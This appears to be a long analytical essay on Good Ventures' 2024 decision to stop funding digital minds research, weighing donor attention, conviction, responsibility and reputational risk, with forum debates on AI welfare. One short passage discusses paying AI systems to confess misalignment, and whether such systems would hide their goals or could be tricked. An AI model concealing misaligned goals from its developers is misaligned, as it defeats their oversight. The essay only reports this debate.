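A donor can accept trusted advisers' conclusion that an area is probably valuable and still not believe in it personally. Moskovitz said that his energy was finite and that he found it harder to devote attention to areas where he lacked conviction.

Moskovitz gave insect welfare as an example. Money for insects could have gone to chickens, cows or pigs, and he was not persuaded that insects were the better choice. He thought he could be convinced, but he had been thinking about it for a long time and still wasn't. The sums were small but growing, and farm animal welfare contained more and more small areas like this. He would much rather see someone who felt strongly about insects "take the wheel".

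The example is slightly odd, because Moskovitz offered it as a non-monetary cost, but money that goes to insects instead of chickens is a monetary one. The non-monetary cost is presumably that a donor who is unconvinced about insects has to keep wondering whether the grants are a mistake, and ten such doubts are more tiring than one, even if each grant is small.

By contrast, he described carrying on with his and Tuna's national political work despite his anxiety about possible retribution. He called this work "a stressful side hustle" in 2024, an election year. It was arguably not effective altruism at all, but he had conviction about it.

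The two cases help explain his rule for what to cut. Good Ventures had concentrated its cuts on areas "somewhere in the intersection of low conviction + highest pain potential", and he added that the pain went beyond reputational risk. Politics would have been an obvious thing to drop if he had gone by stress alone, while going only by conviction might have meant dropping areas that never caused him any trouble. But he can't have applied the rule strictly, since he described insect welfare as a nuisance that was building up, which doesn't sound like the "highest" pain in the portfolio.

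It is also unclear how far the rule explains the withdrawal from digital minds. Moskovitz identified a source of pain, the Terminator misreading, but did not say how much conviction he had about the research. He said he felt "more than fully occupied with AI Safety" and that it deserved more of Good Ventures' resources at that time. After FTX's collapse, he had already written that Good Ventures was underfunding catastrophic risks even without "longtermism math", meaning calculations that give great weight to future generations. One reason was that he had come to expect advanced AI sooner. He may therefore have withdrawn from digital minds because AI safety took priority for his attention, rather than because the field failed some minimum standard of conviction.

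### Responsibility for what the money pays for

Moskovitz complained that everyone else had framed the whole debate as being about reputation. He wanted "agency over our grants" because he cared about what he himself was responsible for. He was tired of seeing "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed only to discover I paid for the platform".

Moskovitz did not name the person. He complained about the rationalist community and its norm of decoupling, which means judging what people say on one subject separately from their opinions on others. Habryka defended the norm, saying that rationalists do not completely dismiss someone on one topic for holding shunned opinions on another. Moskovitz thought that in practice the norm led the community to welcome people with fringe views as long as they also had one contrarian view that was true. He wrote that he could not choose the norms of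 effective altruism, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

This concern differs from concern about reputation because it would apply even to a grant that stayed secret forever. A donor who felt responsible for the result would still have a reason to refuse, because he would know he had paid for it, while a donor who cared only about his reputation would not. Moskovitz's comments suggest that he felt this responsibility at least partly, as does his essay "Works in Progress", which emphasizes duties that limit the pursuit of good results. He told Habryka that he did not expect to live up to Habryka's values and was "only trying to get back into integrity with my own".

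A commenter had proposed that the decision could be explained entirely by Moskovitz being a virtue ethicist, someone who judges actions by the character they express, and preferring to do a few things well rather than many things poorly. Moskovitz replied that the difference between work he endorsed and work he did not described only part of the decision.

Responsibility explains the break with Lightcone much better than it explains the withdrawal from digital minds funding. Moskovitz had specific complaints about whom the rationalists welcomed, but he mentioned no digital minds research he would have been ashamed to fund. A paper on whether an AI system can suffer also doesn't give anyone the kind of platform he objected to.

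### Reputation and political influence

Moskovitz did not deny that reputation mattered, and he felt responsible for his grantees "reputationally or otherwise". One commenter pointed out that most of the bad press about effective altruism concerned areas that Good Ventures would keep funding. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of negative attention would remain, but said he came from "the 'less is less' school of PR". On this view, removing a few sources of criticism is worthwhile even if the largest ones remain.

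Moskovitz also had a practical reason to care about the movement's standing. He saw effective altruism "becoming less and less appealing to other funders" as areas with these problems accumulated, and he believed the two developments were related. If he was right, the problems would reinforce themselves, because fewer funders would join, Good Ventures would remain the dominant donor, and critics would keep holding it responsible for almost everything the movement did.

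He said less about political influence, only listing it among the resources more finite than money. He may have meant that a donor who wants politicians to take AI risk seriously has limited credibility with them, and that each strange-sounding cause uses some of it. That reading would fit the Terminator remark, which was about how outsiders understand AI safety.

Habryka later gave a simpler account in the podcast episode. According to Aceso Under Glass's summary, his main claim was that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. When the episode appeared on LessWrong as *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one commenter objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected this account as an oversimplification. Another thought Moskovitz had been frustrated by particular misreadings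 while "confirming the broad strokes". The first commenter then clarified that reputation had been part of the calculation, but that it was a mistake to reduce everything to it. This seems right, since Moskovitz's own comments show that reputation was one reason but not the only one.

Someone else in the discussion suggested that Moskovitz valued a good reputation for what it provides, such as political influence and fewer demands on his energy, rather than in itself. This explains his position on digital minds well, but it leaves out his feelings about paying for a platform, which a better reputation would not have changed. The objector's own tentative reading, in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, covers more of what Moskovitz wrote. On this reading, he felt morally responsible for keeping his money away from things that might be bad, found it draining to answer for grants he had no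 time to scrutinise, and hoped that new funders would share this burden as well as the cost.

### A budget of hours

An area can be excellent value for money and still be a poor use of a donor's time. Moskovitz gave no figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the donors have $150 million and 100 hours of attention, and are considering three areas.

| Area | Good done (units) | Money | Donors' hours | Units per $1 million | Units per hour |
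|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | $100 million | 80 | 10 | 12.5 |
| B | 320 | $40 million | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Digital minds | 60 | $3 million | 15 | 20 | 4 |

The donors can afford all three areas, which cost $143 million together, but the three would take 115 hours and the donors have only 100. Areas A and B take exactly 100 hours and do 1,320 units of good, compared with 1,060 for A and digital minds and 380 for B and digital minds. The donors could also fund all three by spending 15 fewer hours on A. If the good done in A is proportional to the hours spent on it, that would lose 187.5 units there and gain 60 from digital minds. They therefore drop digital minds because it does the least good per hour, even though it does the most per dollar.

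This offers an answer to the commenter who asked why digital minds should need more bandwidth than AI safety. The field only has to take more hours for the amount of good it does, not more hours in total. That is plausible for a small new field, because the donors have to learn the arguments, form an opinion and answer questions whether they spend $3 million or $100 million. Moskovitz wrote that digital minds did not need much money at this stage, and that he hoped for a funder who would "also engage with the intellectual and comms work".

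Weak conviction makes the problem worse if ten hours on a doubtful cause are as draining as fifteen on one the donor believes in. But the conclusion depends on how many hours the field needs, which Moskovitz never estimated. In the example, an hour spent on A does 12.5 units of good, so digital minds would be worth funding if it took less than 4.8 hours (60 divided by 12.5). The decision would therefore reverse if someone else handled a little more than ten of the fifteen hours.

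One commenter doubted that Moskovitz needed to spend the hours. To the commenter, he seemed to feel that he had to defend or engage with everything Open Philanthropy funded, when he could simply give to things he thought were good. The commenter argued that the world copes with billionaires who spend fortunes on yachts, so it can cope with billionaires who don't explain their grants. This is a strong objection to the time Moskovitz spent arguing on the forum, but a weaker one to his general concern, because people tend to see a grant as an endorsement and don't see a yacht that way. Silence would not have helped with the responsibility he felt either, because a donor who refuses on principle to pay for something will still refuse if it takes less of his time.

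### Why Open Philanthropy could not take over the work

A commenter wondered why Good Ventures could not also hand these other burdens to Open Philanthropy, which already found and investigated the grants. The commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy might be looking for the best individual opportunities without taking enough responsibility for how its money changed the surrounding fields.

Moskovitz gave his clearest answer in his argument with Habryka, who had urged him to let Open Philanthropy judge whether Lightcone's work reduced the risk from AI, or to judge it himself if he had time. Moskovitz replied that time was "precisely the problem", and that he had disagreed with the outcomes too often to trust by default. He added, "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either."

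Moskovitz's distrust of his advisers was probably narrower than a break with them. When Berger was about to become sole chief executive, Moskovitz had written that Berger had his "full confidence", and in June 2024 Good Ventures still planned to give more through Open Philanthropy. He expressed the distrust in a dispute about the rationalist community, and it concerned results that he later disliked. Open Philanthropy's main skill was estimating how much good a grant would do, so it could be right about that and still recommend a grant that Moskovitz would regret. He admitted that he could not reliably predict his regrets himself.

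Staff could have saved him some of the fifteen hours in the example by reading the research, summarising the disputes and dealing with journalists, but they could not be convinced on his behalf or stop outsiders from associating the grants with him. A commenter proposed that Good Ventures give a large endowment to an independent organisation and then tell critics that it no longer controlled the decisions. Moskovitz had once suggested this himself. His team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that answer, and he had come to agree, partly because of a dispute in San Francisco over an old grant. An endowment would have required much less of his attention, but he would still have felt responsible for the results.

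Exceptions were also difficult to delegate, because a programme officer has to explain an unusual grant to the donors, which uses the attention the restrictions were meant to save. Moskovitz did not work in Open Philanthropy's office, so he trusted Habryka's account of the caution among its staff and acknowledged "a chilling effect from my decisions". He wrote that he had not been aiming for this and would try to mitigate it.

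Later in 2024, a critic commenting on *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser's post about misconceptions, suggested that an adviser who has to stay "in-sync" with a donor will also find it hard to keep concluding that the donor is wrong. The critic therefore expected Open Philanthropy's cost-effectiveness estimates to be least accurate where Good Ventures had strong opinions connected with reputation. The argument is plausible, but the critic gave no example of an estimate that had shifted this way. Replying to other points in the same comment, Muehlhauser wrote that even the staff who worked on AI disagreed a good deal about which grants to recommend.

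Moskovitz's preferred solution was to find more donors, who could contribute attention and conviction as well as money. He argued that his apparent power over Open Philanthropy came from its lack of other funders, not from formal control, and that he would be happy to leave its board or see the board expanded. A new donor for insect welfare or Lightcone would solve most of his problem, because he would no longer be funding them.

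A new donor would do less to prevent the Terminator misreading, since the public could connect digital minds with AI safety no matter who funded the research. A commenter made a similar point to Moskovitz and added that other funders might be less careful about publicity than Good Ventures was. Moskovitz replied that risky things carry several kinds of risk, and that spreading the work across funders "mitigates some of them, some of the time".

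## Whether the decision expressed doubt about the value of the work

Moskovitz hoped that someone else would fund research on digital minds, which he would have had no reason to do if he thought it was worthless. Some readers nevertheless took the decision as a judgment of the field's value. They did not distinguish between three claims: that the research has little value, that the donors were not personally convinced of its value, and that the donors thought it valuable but were unwilling to accept the consequences of supporting it.

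Only the first claim is a verdict on the research itself. The table sets out how donors would probably behave in each case.

| If the donors thought the research was... | Would they want others to fund it? | What would bring them back? |
|---|---|---|
| of little value | No, or they wouldn't care | Better evidence that the research does good |
| probably valuable, without being convinced themselves | Yes, ideally someone who believed in it | Stronger arguments, or time to study them |
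| valuable, but too costly to stand behind | Yes, if this shared or reduced the cost | Lower costs, or other funders to share them |

Moskovitz's hope for another funder counts against the idea that he saw little value in the research. But it doesn't show whether he lacked conviction or thought the downsides were too great, because he would have welcomed another funder in either case.

### What the donors said about merit

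In its June 2024 statement, Good Ventures told the grantees who were losing funding that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work". This is weak evidence of its view of the work, since funders tend to say something similar to people they turn down, whatever they think. The sentence was also about existing grantees, so strictly it doesn't cover digital minds.

Good Ventures' admission that it was "very likely" passing up significant opportunities for impact is more telling. A foundation that tries to do as much good as possible gains little by writing this about work it considers worthless. But the admission covered all the areas together, and would be true even if only one or two were excellent.

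Moskovitz was more direct in the comments on Berger's post, writing that he believed the areas were "all valuable (in expectation anyway)". The expected value of a project is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely they are. A project with a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of good, and otherwise none, is worth 10 units in expectation even though it will almost certainly fail. Moskovitz could therefore have believed the areas were valuable in expectation and still had a great deal of doubt about them. He also didn't compare them here with other uses of the money, and that comparison was what bothered him about insect welfare.

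Moskovitz went further on digital minds. He placed them within the circle of moral concern, denied thinking that work on them was bad on balance, and hoped to see the research funded. A person can care about possible minds and still expect today's research to do nothing for them, so his hope for funding is better evidence of his view of the research than his moral concern is.

Moskovitz's kind words about the field may have been merely diplomatic, since he risked little by offering them and was replying to people who were upset with him. However, he openly criticised Open Philanthropy's judgement in the same discussion, so he had little reason to flatter the few people who worked on digital minds. Good Ventures' later return to the field, which Berger announced in October 2025, is consistent with a favourable view of the work, but also with a change of mind about its merit.

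### The "euphemism" charge

A commenter charged that "limited capacity" was a euphemism for disbelief, and the suspicion has some basis. Good Ventures did not say which areas it left for lack of belief and which for lack of time, and Moskovitz confirmed that a lack of conviction was part of the reason in the case of insects. But Good Ventures did not hide that belief was a factor, since the commenter found the words "more bought in" in its own announcement.

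Belief also depends partly on capacity, so the charge separates the two too sharply. People usually become convinced of an unfamiliar cause by reading about it and by questioning and arguing with people who know it. A donor without time for this will stay unconvinced by a new field however good it is, and could truthfully cite either a lack of time or a lack of conviction. Habryka's first guess included this link, since he thought that Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade the donors. The phrase "more bought in" is decent evidence that the donors felt less committed to the areas they dropped than to those they kept, but poor evidence that they had examined digital minds research and judged it inadequate.

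The anonymous claim that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders also wanted to leave the dropped areas was second-hand and did not specify which areas. It would matter more if it were true of digital minds, because the leaders' job was to judge merit, but Berger had reported that staff were interested in digital minds. Even leaders who agreed with the donors might have done so to spare them trouble.

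Moskovitz probably thought the research worthwhile, felt less strongly about it than about AI safety, and did not want to take on the problems that came with it. The only specific problem he raised was the Terminator misreading, in a comment he later partly withdrew. Nothing he wrote in 2024 suggests that he considered the field worthless.

### The argument that the research could wait

The news also set off an argument about the merits of the research. Ozzie Gooen, a forum user who said they were not an expert in digital minds, thought most of the questions could wait until after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Gooen expected little or no AI suffering before AGI and little "lock-in" afterwards, so people could still reverse early choices about how to treat digital minds. Gooen also expected AGI to make everyone much better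 at reasoning about these questions.

If all of this is right, research in 2024 would have achieved little, because nobody was suffering yet, nothing permanent was about to happen, and far better researchers were coming. But the case for waiting depends on all three claims. Even if nobody is suffering yet, the work may still be urgent if early choices are hard to reverse, and better research later would come too late for any beings who suffer before it is done.

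One commenter compared this to factory farming. People could once have argued for waiting until cheap factory-farmed food was widespread before working out the welfare of farmed animals. Now that so many people eat it, factory farming is much harder to roll back. Gooen answered that the cases differ because AGI will improve people's ability to think the question through. This seems only a partial answer. Many people who eat factory-farmed meat already know roughly how the animals live, so the industry persists mostly because of habit and money, and better reasoning would not remove either. Companies and customers who depended on digital workers would have similar reasons to ignore arguments about those workers' welfare.

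Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted Gooen's expectations about lock-in and better reasoning but doubted that they made it safe to wait. He gave about a 75% chance that there would be little or no AI suffering before AGI, which he did not find very reassuring. He also pointed out that "post-AGI" might mean two years after AGI, amid extremely rapid change and with vast numbers of digital minds already existing.

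Greenblatt thought Gooen had overlooked a critical period in which AGI exists, humans may still be in control and society looks much as it does now. People would then have to decide how to treat AI systems before anyone had used AGI to resolve the philosophical questions. Greenblatt also saw a substantial chance that the moral patienthood of AI would become a huge issue in the coming years, and wanted the field to have better views and proposals by then. This is perhaps the best reason not to wait, because governments will need advice if millions of people come to believe that their chatbots suffer, even if the belief is false.

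Greenblatt also suggested a more immediate use for the research. Developers might pay AI systems to reveal that they are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. To make such an offer, developers would need to know what the systems want, if anything. Wei Dai, another forum user, was sceptical, arguing that an AI system would suspect a trick because developers could use its confession to train the misalignment away. Dai also thought that fooling a system into trusting such an offer would probably be easier than making an honest one. The objection weakens the proposal more than the case for the research, because investigating what AI systems want could be useful even without such deals.

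### AI Welfare Debate Week

The argument resumed in a more organised form two weeks later, when the EA Forum held a debate week on AI welfare, meaning how well or badly things go for AI systems, if they can go well or badly for them at all. The Forum's *AI Welfare Debate Week (2024)* dates the event to 1–7 July 2024 and lists posts that include Andreas Mogensen's research agenda for digital minds. Toby Tremlett had set the question on 18 June, four days after Berger's post, in *Announcing AI Welfare Debate Week (July 1-7)*. Forum users were to mark on a scale how far they agreed that "AI welfare should be an EA priority". The announcement did not mention Good Ventures, though a commenter cited its decision as context.

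More than 550 people voted, and 27 people wrote or co-wrote posts. The votes were spread widely along the scale, so voters reached no consensus. During the week, 53 people moved their vote by at least a quarter of the scale, which suggests that opinion was still fairly open to change.

Voters explained their choices in *Discussion Thread*, a companion page to the vote. One voter would have waited because people would understand AI much better later and could probably fix most mistakes once they knew more. The voter thought preventing extinction should be funded first because extinction can't be reversed. Another participant replied that it would be valuable to have experts ready when the public discussion starts, and guessed that training them would take three years to set up and three more to carry out. The first voter answered that other discussions would follow and that experts could be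 trained then.

Both agreed that the discussion would come, but they differed over whether missing the start of it would do lasting harm, which is again the question of lock-in. On that question, another voter noted that Hinduism has long discouraged eating meat in India and that factory farming is less widespread there. This voter worried less about suffering than about the possibility that people would build a comfortable future for themselves and never create the many happy artificial minds that could have shared it.

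One participant in the wider debate called digital minds "super important" but thought research on their welfare should wait. This person put the value of a good long-term future above 10^60 happy human lives, and the harm from near-term AI suffering far below 10^20. Since the second number is negligible compared with the first, they argued, humanity should secure its survival first and study digital welfare afterwards.

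The argument depends on early attitudes to AI not persisting, an assumption its author later marked as the questionable part. If research now had a one-in-a-billion chance of making the long-term future 1% better, the expected gain would be 10^60 × 10^-9 × 10^-2, or 10^49 lives, which is also far more than 10^20. Someone pointed out in *Discussion Thread* that the size of the future multiplies the value of safety work and welfare work alike, so it cannot decide between them. The choice depends on which changes the long-term outcome more for the same money, and nobody in the debate had a good estimate of that.

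The wording of the question makes the votes hard to interpret. Toby Tremlett defined a "priority" as something that should receive 5% of the talent and funding that was "unrestricted", meaning open to effective altruist reasoning about causes. One commenter pointed out that a person who strongly favoured 3% would have to vote as if they opposed the cause. Another calculated that, if the 5% applied to the next year or so, funders would have to find ways to spend about $10 million on AI welfare by the end of 2025. That is more than twenty times what Open Philanthropy had recommended for the Montreal project on AI consciousness.

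A commenter on *Making AI Welfare an EA priority requires justifications*, a post critical of the motion, assumed a much larger sum, $50 million a year. The commenter considered AI welfare important but thought the field lacked the trained people and the strategy to absorb that much, and that trying could easily make things worse. The two sums differ partly because the definition did not specify a period or the pool of money.

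Another voter chose "moderately disagree" but could not imagine giving the field less than 2% of effective altruism's resources. At the lower of the two estimates, 2% would be about $4 million, roughly nine times the Montreal grants. Judged by the vote alone, this person would have seemed to oppose the field, but they would have greatly expanded it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

People can make the same mistake about a funding cut. Suppose an outsider learns that a donor has stopped funding a field, or declined to enter it, and wants to know whether the donor doubts the work. Before the news, the outsider thought doubt was 50% likely. Suppose also that donors who doubt a field cut it 90% of the time, and that donors who think well of a field but are badly stretched cut it 60% of the time.

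Out of 100 such donors, 50 doubt the work and 45 of them make the cut. The other 50 think well of it, and 30 of them make the cut anyway. Doubters therefore account for 45 of the 75 cuts, or 60%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(doubt | cut) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

The news should raise the outsider's estimate that the donors doubt the field's value only from 50% to 60%, because donors who are short of time drop many things they like. If favourable donors had plenty of time and cut a field only 10% of the time, doubters would account for 45 of 50 cuts, and the estimate should be 90%. An outsider who forgets how little time the donors have will be far too confident that they disapprove.

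A donor's later statement can outweigh the cut as evidence of whether the donor doubts the value of the work. Suppose 80% of the favourable donors who make the cut say they hope others will fund the work, and 30% of the doubters who make it say the same out of politeness. On average, that leaves 24 favourable donors and 13.5 doubters who make the statement, so the probability of doubt falls to 36%, lower than before the news of the cut.

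Most outsiders care more about whether the field is good than about the donor's opinion of it, and a cut is even weaker evidence of the field's quality than of the donor's opinion. Suppose half of all fields are good, and donors doubt 60% of the bad ones and 40% of the good ones. A field then has a 40% chance of being good if a donor doubts it and a 60% chance if the donor favours it. If the cut makes it 60% likely that the donor doubts the field, the chance that the field is good falls from 50% to 48% (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6).

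### Why people who defer to Open Philanthropy may over-read a cut

Many people in effective altruism had neither the time nor the training to compare causes themselves, so they used Open Philanthropy's budget as a guide. A commenter on Berger's post knew of a few who had decided to divide their own money or time the way Open Philanthropy divided its money. The commenter thought this gave the budget far too much weight, and wanted Open Philanthropy to remind readers that many of its priorities reflected the particular opinions of Tuna, Moskovitz and its executives.

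People had some reason to read a declined grant as a sign of doubt about its value. In the comments on "lukeprog's quick takes", Muehlhauser's later post on misconceptions, a critic argued that when Open Philanthropy declined to recommend a grant for Good Ventures to fund, outsiders used to be able to roughly infer that most of its staff did not think the grant more cost-effective than those it did recommend. Muehlhauser replied that this had never been true, because staff disagreed about which grants were good enough and never settled the matter by majority vote. The critic was unpersuaded, and recalled staff saying until late 2023 that it would be extraordinary to reject a grant that most of them thought substantially better than average.

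They may have meant different things, since an organisation can disagree about borderline grants and still rarely refuse one that most of its staff consider outstanding. Either way, outsiders could no longer make the inference from Good Ventures' decisions after June 2024. Muehlhauser agreed with the critic that people should avoid the phrase "OP is funding", because it blurred the difference between what Open Philanthropy recommended and what a donor agreed to pay for.

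People discussing digital minds had already blurred the distinction between Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy. The commenter who gave context for Debate Week wrote that Good Ventures, "and by extension OpenPhil", had pulled out of artificial sentience, and a voter referred to Open Philanthropy "defunding it". Someone who deferred to Open Philanthropy's research would naturally take this as a judgement by its researchers. If other donors then stayed away for the same reason, an observer might mistake one decision for several separate rejections.

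Such deference could also do harm in a small field. Under Berger's logarithmic model, the next dollar does more good after a large funder leaves, if the work is as good as before. A donor who takes the departure as proof of poor quality will leave just when their money would do the most good. Another commenter responded to the announcement by suggesting instead that donors move much of their giving towards work that Open Philanthropy could not support because of its donors' preferences.

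Berger's post should have made this easier to see for digital minds than for any other area, because it distinguished the staff's interest from the donors' refusal. Interest in exploring a field is much weaker than a recommendation, but someone who trusted the staff's judgement of causes should have thought slightly better of digital minds research after reading the post.

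## Whether funding digital minds carries a reputational cost

Research can be worth doing and still embarrass its funders. Moskovitz wrote that work on digital minds could hurt effective altruism through the Terminator misreading, but he gave no example of this happening. The forum users who argued with him also had little evidence, and most relied on how they expected journalists, friends and other donors to react.

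### Robot minds as a headline

Nick Laing, a forum user, made the most detailed case that funding digital minds carries a reputational cost. Highly educated friends outside effective altruism had told Laing that they found digital minds research very strange, and they often flatly disagreed with spending money on it. Laing also sketched a hostile article accusing rich people in Silicon Valley of putting a hobby ahead of the millions of people who are suffering now. Its headline was about millions poured into the welfare of robot minds that don't exist yet.

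In 2024 "millions" would have been an exaggeration, at least for Open Philanthropy, which had recommended less than half a million dollars for the Montreal project on AI consciousness. The rest of the attack would have been hard to rebut in a sentence. Effective altruists are also more exposed to it than most donors, because they ask people to compare how much good different causes do. An opera patron isn't expected to show that opera does more good than malaria nets, but a grant that seems frivolous can make effective altruists look hypocritical as well as odd.

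Laing called the evidence from friends weak and the risk "smallish but significant". Habryka would have been very surprised if digital minds, of all subjects, turned out to damage a funder's reputation. He argued that people can describe anything in a distorted and insulting way, so the existence of such a description is weak evidence of how much damage it will do. He expected smart people to find the question interesting and to understand why someone would want to research it.

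A headline about a billionaire paying to stun shrimp would be about as easy to write as one about digital minds, yet Laing had not heard of any major press trouble over shrimp or wild animals. A commenter who supported that work agreed that it had caused none so far, but thought people saw it as risky anyway. Laing had also pointed out that strangeness and bad publicity don't always go together. Buying Wytham Abbey wasn't weird, but many people thought it was inconsistent with the movement's values. If that is right, funding for digital minds is most vulnerable to the charge that donors are neglecting people in need, and that charge would be stronger against a large programme than against a few research grants.

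Laing and Habryka also had different audiences in mind. A politician whose voters have read the headline may trust AI safety advocates less, while a philosophy student may become interested in AI safety because its funders take strange questions seriously. The same grant could therefore reduce the movement's political influence and help it attract researchers. Moskovitz was worried about how outsiders understood AI safety, so Habryka's confidence in smart people did not really address his concern.

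Neither side cited a survey. To measure the Terminator effect, a survey could describe the same AI safety donor to two groups, mention grants for digital minds to only one of them, and ask both how far they trust the donor's warnings about AI. Without such a result, any estimate of the effect is guesswork. A poll on whether AI could ever be conscious would not have settled the argument, because someone can think the idea absurd and still not care that a billionaire pays for research on it.

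### What the press attacked

The best argument that funding digital minds does not damage a donor's reputation came from a commenter who did a quick Google search for the past year's negative coverage of effective altruism. The commenter reported that most of it, and perhaps all, concerned areas that Good Ventures would continue to fund, with Wytham Abbey a possible exception. The articles were mainly about AI risk, FTX and billionaire philanthropy, and mentioned digital sentience only in a few offhand remarks.

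This is useful evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because there was so little funding to criticise. The Montreal grants made up about 0.1% of what Open Philanthropy recommended in 2021. If hostile articles were spread in proportion to funding, about one in a thousand would have been about digital minds, and a quick search would probably have missed it. Even a few offhand remarks may be more than the field's proportionate share. The coverage suggests that tiny grants for digital minds did no visible harm, but we can infer little from it about how much criticism a programme of $10 million a year would have attracted.

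Later coverage also concentrated on other subjects. After Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, Fox News reported criticism of it for funding "radical projects", including campaigns against ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, and groups that wanted to defund the police. Unlike digital minds at the time, policing and immigration already divided American voters, so a journalist didn't have to explain to readers why they should care.

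Habryka responded to Moskovitz's "less is less" view of publicity by saying that there would be a lot less positive attention too. Withdrawing from digital minds should have little effect on either positive or negative attention, because hardly anyone outside the movement had heard of the field. "Less is less" therefore makes more sense here as protection against future trouble than as a way to reduce the criticism Moskovitz was already getting. He wrote that Good Ventures would still fund "a lot of weird things", so he was not trying to make the whole portfolio respectable.

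Habryka also thought that Moskovitz might be inviting more pressure by showing that threats to his reputation worked. He believed, though less firmly than his other views, that this would make Moskovitz's life more unpleasant overall. The argument assumes that critics can see what their complaints have achieved. Moskovitz made this harder by refusing to publish a list of the dropped areas, which is a point in favour of his secrecy. But his remark about Terminator scenarios was public, so anyone who wanted to embarrass him over digital minds knew that he was sensitive about the subject.

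Caution can also damage a reputation. In a LessWrong discussion later in 2024, a commenter who was fairly comfortable with political compromise said that many policy people and journalists thought poorly of Open Philanthropy even though it avoided controversial grants. The commenter blamed this partly on propaganda against people who worry about AI, and partly on Open Philanthropy's own habits, such as indirect communication and playing down how much one billionaire limited its priorities.

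The risk may also fade as a field matures. The commenter who supported work on shrimp cited Wild Animal Initiative, which studies the welfare of wild animals. They were extremely confident that the group would not exist without earlier, much stranger-sounding work by effective altruists. They were also fairly confident that it no longer posed any risk to the movement's image, because outsiders now saw it as an ordinary scientific organisation. By contrast, welfare campaigns for farmed chickens were already under way before effective altruists began to fund them.

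This is one success story, chosen with hindsight, and some fields that seem strange never gain acceptance. Still, digital minds research could plausibly gain it if the field came to consist mostly of experiments and published papers. The embarrassment would then fall mainly on the first funders. A donor who waited could avoid it, but only if somebody else paid for the early work.

### Whether unusual ideas attract donors

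Habryka went further and claimed that a very substantial part of the funding that did not come through Open Philanthropy was due to the movement's "weirder" work. He named three donors: Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Jed McCaleb, who also made a fortune in cryptocurrency. If Habryka was right, the movement would lose both standing and money by dropping such work to protect its reputation.

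Moskovitz asked whether Habryka really meant that Good Ventures' past actions had brought in these three. Habryka listed organisations he believed had played major roles, including LessWrong, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of research on AI risk. He also listed open discussion of neglected questions such as wild animal suffering, mind uploading and the long-run future of civilisation. He gave the example of "Eternity in Six Hours", a paper on how a civilisation could spread between galaxies.

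Moskovitz found it counterintuitive that the three donors would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy. He also suspected that a different approach could have built a much larger coalition, though he saw no good way to resolve the disagreement.

Habryka's example supports only part of his case. "Eternity in Six Hours" came out in 2013, before GiveWell Labs took the name Open Philanthropy Project, so unusual ideas could evidently attract interest without Good Ventures' money. That makes it plausible that strange research appeals to some rich people, but less plausible that Good Ventures was responsible for the appeal. Habryka's warning about the future is stronger. If researchers leave these subjects because nobody will pay them, the next potential donor will find less to interest them.

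McCaleb's later giving fits Habryka's view. According to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, The Navigation Fund, a foundation that McCaleb started, committed to sustaining Rethink Priorities' work on insect welfare through 2026. At least one of the three was therefore willing to fund an area that Good Ventures had dropped. Rethink Priorities also found some other money for digital sentience, but no long-term commitments, so some strange topics may not find a replacement funder.

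Moskovitz's suspicion about a larger coalition is harder to test, because nobody can count the donors who looked at the movement, found it too strange and gave their money elsewhere. Parts of the movement had put off Moskovitz himself. He suggested that Habryka treat the episode as evidence about how attractive these ideas were to people Habryka might care about, instead of concluding that "it is the constituents who are wrong!" Habryka agreed that some update of this kind was appropriate.

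This exchange probably supports Moskovitz's view of the rationalist community, which had lost its largest funder because of its habits. It is weaker evidence about digital minds, since that topic had not driven him away from the movement.

### How blame reached Good Ventures

A donor who wants to support risky work without being blamed for it might have someone else choose the grants. A commenter had suggested that Moskovitz do this by endowing a legally independent organisation with one lump sum, which it could spend quickly before closing or pay out at a required minimum rate each year. Moskovitz had come to believe that critics would blame Good Ventures for the grants anyway.

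His example was Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's chief prosecutor until voters recalled him in 2022. Moskovitz wrote that many people in the city reviled him and Tuna for supporting Boudin. In fact, he had not voted for Boudin and did not vote in the recall. The only connection was a 2019 grant that he and Tuna had made, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported Boudin. They published a statement explaining this, which helped a little but did not substantially change the story.

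Other funders had much closer ties to Boudin. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *MacArthur, the San Francisco DA, and the Pitfalls of Funding Government Programs*, the MacArthur Foundation made a $5.2 million grant to support his effort to reduce the city's jail population. His successor's office later ended the relationship because it disagreed with the foundation about how to spend the money. MacArthur had chosen to back Boudin's policy, while Good Ventures had funded an organisation to do something else. If local critics blamed Moskovitz anyway, their blame did not depend on how closely a funder was tied to Boudin.

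Moskovitz's second example was FTX. He wrote that having another large foundation in the movement had not protected him from reputational risk, because outsiders saw him as just another "adherent of SBF's worldview" (Sam Bankman-Fried's). The blame in San Francisco had followed a grant, but no money had passed in the FTX case, and he was blamed for belonging to the same movement. If he had endowed a new organisation, he would have been connected to it in both ways, since he would have provided its money and it would presumably have belonged to effective altruism.

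Time and legal separation may not help much either. Open Philanthropy turned its criminal justice programme into a separate organisation, Just Impact, in late 2021, but Fox News was still reporting criticism of the old grants at least four years later. That criticism seems to concern money given before the split, so it is better evidence that blame lasts than that it passes to a successor. Even people inside effective altruism tended not to distinguish between the funders. Jacob Eliosoff, another forum user, observed that grantees had mostly seen Moskovitz, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as one "aggregate blob" that the money came from.

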